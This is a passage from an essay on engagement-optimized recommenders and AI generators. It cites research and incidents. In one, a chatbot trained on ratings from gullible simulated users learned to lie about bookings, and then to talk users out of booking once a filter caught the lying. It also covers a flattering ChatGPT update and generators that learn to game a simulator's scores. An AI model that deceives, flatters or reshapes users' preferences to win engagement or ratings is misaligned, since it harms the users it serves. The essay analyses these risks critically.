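The obvious safeguards helped less than the researchers had expected. Adding safety training data made little difference, even when it was up to three quarters of the total. Having another model filter out harmful conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. The simulated ratings came from a language model that Williams and colleagues had instructed to be gullible, so the experiment shows what a chatbot can learn if some users are gullible, but doesn't measure how many are.

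A feed has better information for this purpose than a chatbot, since it holds months of viewing history. Engineers also judge changes to it by their average effect. Suppose a new generator raises viewing by 50% among the 2% of users least able to stop and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The test result is a gain of 1%. Kuaishou reported a gain of about that size for its full system over the version without generated video. An engineer looking only at the average couldn't tell a slight improvement for everybody from a large effect on a few.

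### How fast a generator learns, and unlearns

A woodworker who posts three videos a week gets about 150 results a year to learn from, and may ignore them. A generator can learn from every viewer at once, perhaps before anyone has seen its work. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on histories from a short-video platform to predict whether a given user would like, share, save, dislike or comment on a given video. They then used its predictions to score a second model's choices. Real logs contain only a user's reaction to the video she saw, but the simulator can estimate her reactions to several alternatives from the same starting point, which reinforcement learning needs.

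Four of the seven researchers are affiliated with ByteDance. Their second model recommends existing items and doesn't generate any, and they tested it on multiple-choice questions built from shopping and local reviews, not on live users. But the simulator works from a video's title, tags and description, so in principle it could score a script that nobody has filmed. If it predicts people's responses incorrectly, a generator trained on it would learn to get high scores from the simulator rather than to appeal to people.

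Meta's chat characters are closer to a deployed case. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with engagement as the stated goal. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight versions on the public for seven days each, and seven raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth.

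Engagement seems harder to train on than it sounds. Nie and colleagues found users' behavior so noisy that the main reward came from paid annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The team used only two signals from users, the chance that someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes and the chance of a thumbs-up, and only to select training examples. The characters also got better at following instructions, with violations falling from 26.6% to 5.8%. So optimizing for engagement didn't crowd out everything else, though a seven-day test can't detect whether users regret the habit after six months.

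De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in recommenders as promising but still largely experimental. Advertising systems at Kuaishou, Meta and ByteDance have gone further, tuning generators to audience response with live users. This is good evidence that platforms can tune generators this way quickly, but applying that conclusion to ordinary posts is still an extrapolation.

A system without human creators can also be corrected faster. If a platform decides that its target is harmful, it can change one formula, while millions of creators who have learned to write clickbait will unlearn it only as their earnings fall. For example, on April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became excessively flattering, users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update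 three days later. OpenAI said the ratings had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check.

Corrections rarely come much faster than that, and this one happened because the fault was obvious to almost everyone. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its measurements and its trial with users looked good. A fault that affected only 2% of users would have produced far fewer complaints. The platform must also be willing to correct the fault, which is less likely when the harmful version earns more.

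### Ranking by what people say they want

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform collect a little extra data to find out which kind of engagement it is getting. The simplest way is to ask users a question such as "Was this worth your time?" Instead of ranking by predicted engagement E alone, the platform can then rank by a·E + b·S, where S is the predicted answer and the company chooses the weights a and b.

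Facebook tried something close to this. In November 2020 *The New York Times* reported that the company had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict the answers, and moved the "bad" posts down the feed in a test. Users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker version that didn't reduce visits. The evidence is a newspaper's account of internal documents, without figures, but it comes from a real feed and suggests that b will stay small wherever a larger b would reduce the platform's traffic.

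In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues, working from outside the company, found a similar gap on Twitter. They collected the posts that the site's engagement ranking chose for each participant and the posts that participant would have seen in chronological order, and asked about both. The ranking favored angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users didn't prefer the political posts it chose. When the researchers reordered the posts by users' answers, anger and hostility fell, but the share of posts from users' own political side rose. They reordered the posts only in their data, so the study can't show how people would have behaved after a month of such a feed.

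Surveys would correct a generator less reliably than they would correct a recommender. Like a survey answer, a thumbs-up is a stated preference, and the chatbot that learned to lie about bookings learned it from thumbs-up ratings. A recommender can only pick the human-made video most likely to get a good answer, and the video's maker probably wasn't thinking about the survey. A generator can learn to make whatever gets a good answer, including things the viewer would rate differently if she knew more. This is a reason to keep some survey questions out of training and use them only as a check.

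### Whether the feed changes what people want

If the viewer's tastes can change, rather than staying fixed as assumed so far, a system can raise engagement either by finding what she likes or by shifting her tastes toward what is easy to supply.

Suppose a viewer finishes 50 of every 100 woodworking videos and 40 of every 100 prank videos, and that a month of watching pranks would raise the second figure to 60. A recommender that maximizes finished videos over one month shows her woodworking. One that maximizes them over ten months shows her pranks, because at 100 videos a month she would finish 580 prank videos (40 in the first month and 60 in each of the next nine), compared with 500 woodworking videos. Optimizing for long-term retention is a common answer to worries about clickbait, and a good one, since viewers who feel cheated leave, but a longer horizon also increases what a system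 can gain by changing a viewer's preferences.

Human-made supply limits this a little, because woodworkers keep uploading regardless of what the recommender would favor. A fully generated feed would lack that check. De Pasquale and colleagues model the loop between a viewer and her feed as a pair of equations, in which her next state depends on her current state and on what the system recommends. They discuss how this loop can narrow what people see and push their opinions apart.

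The evidence that feeds change what people want to watch at any scale is weak. The best evidence is about habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people who were paid to cut their social media use for a few weeks kept using it less after the payments stopped, so current use does affect later demand. But that is an effect on how much people watch, and it is little evidence that a feed can shift someone's interest from woodworking to pranks. The trial experiments found large changes in a juror's opinion, but they used a language model as the juror.

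Longer horizons have also been hard to exploit so far. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, which in theory should favor manipulation that works gradually. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm over training on one or two steps. They attribute this to weak methods and expect the result to change with better ones.

A platform could test whether its feed changes viewers' tastes by giving two groups different feeds for six months, then giving both the same varied feed and comparing what they choose to watch. A lasting difference would mean that the first feeds had changed viewers' tastes, while one that faded within days would mean that they had only served tastes the viewers already had.
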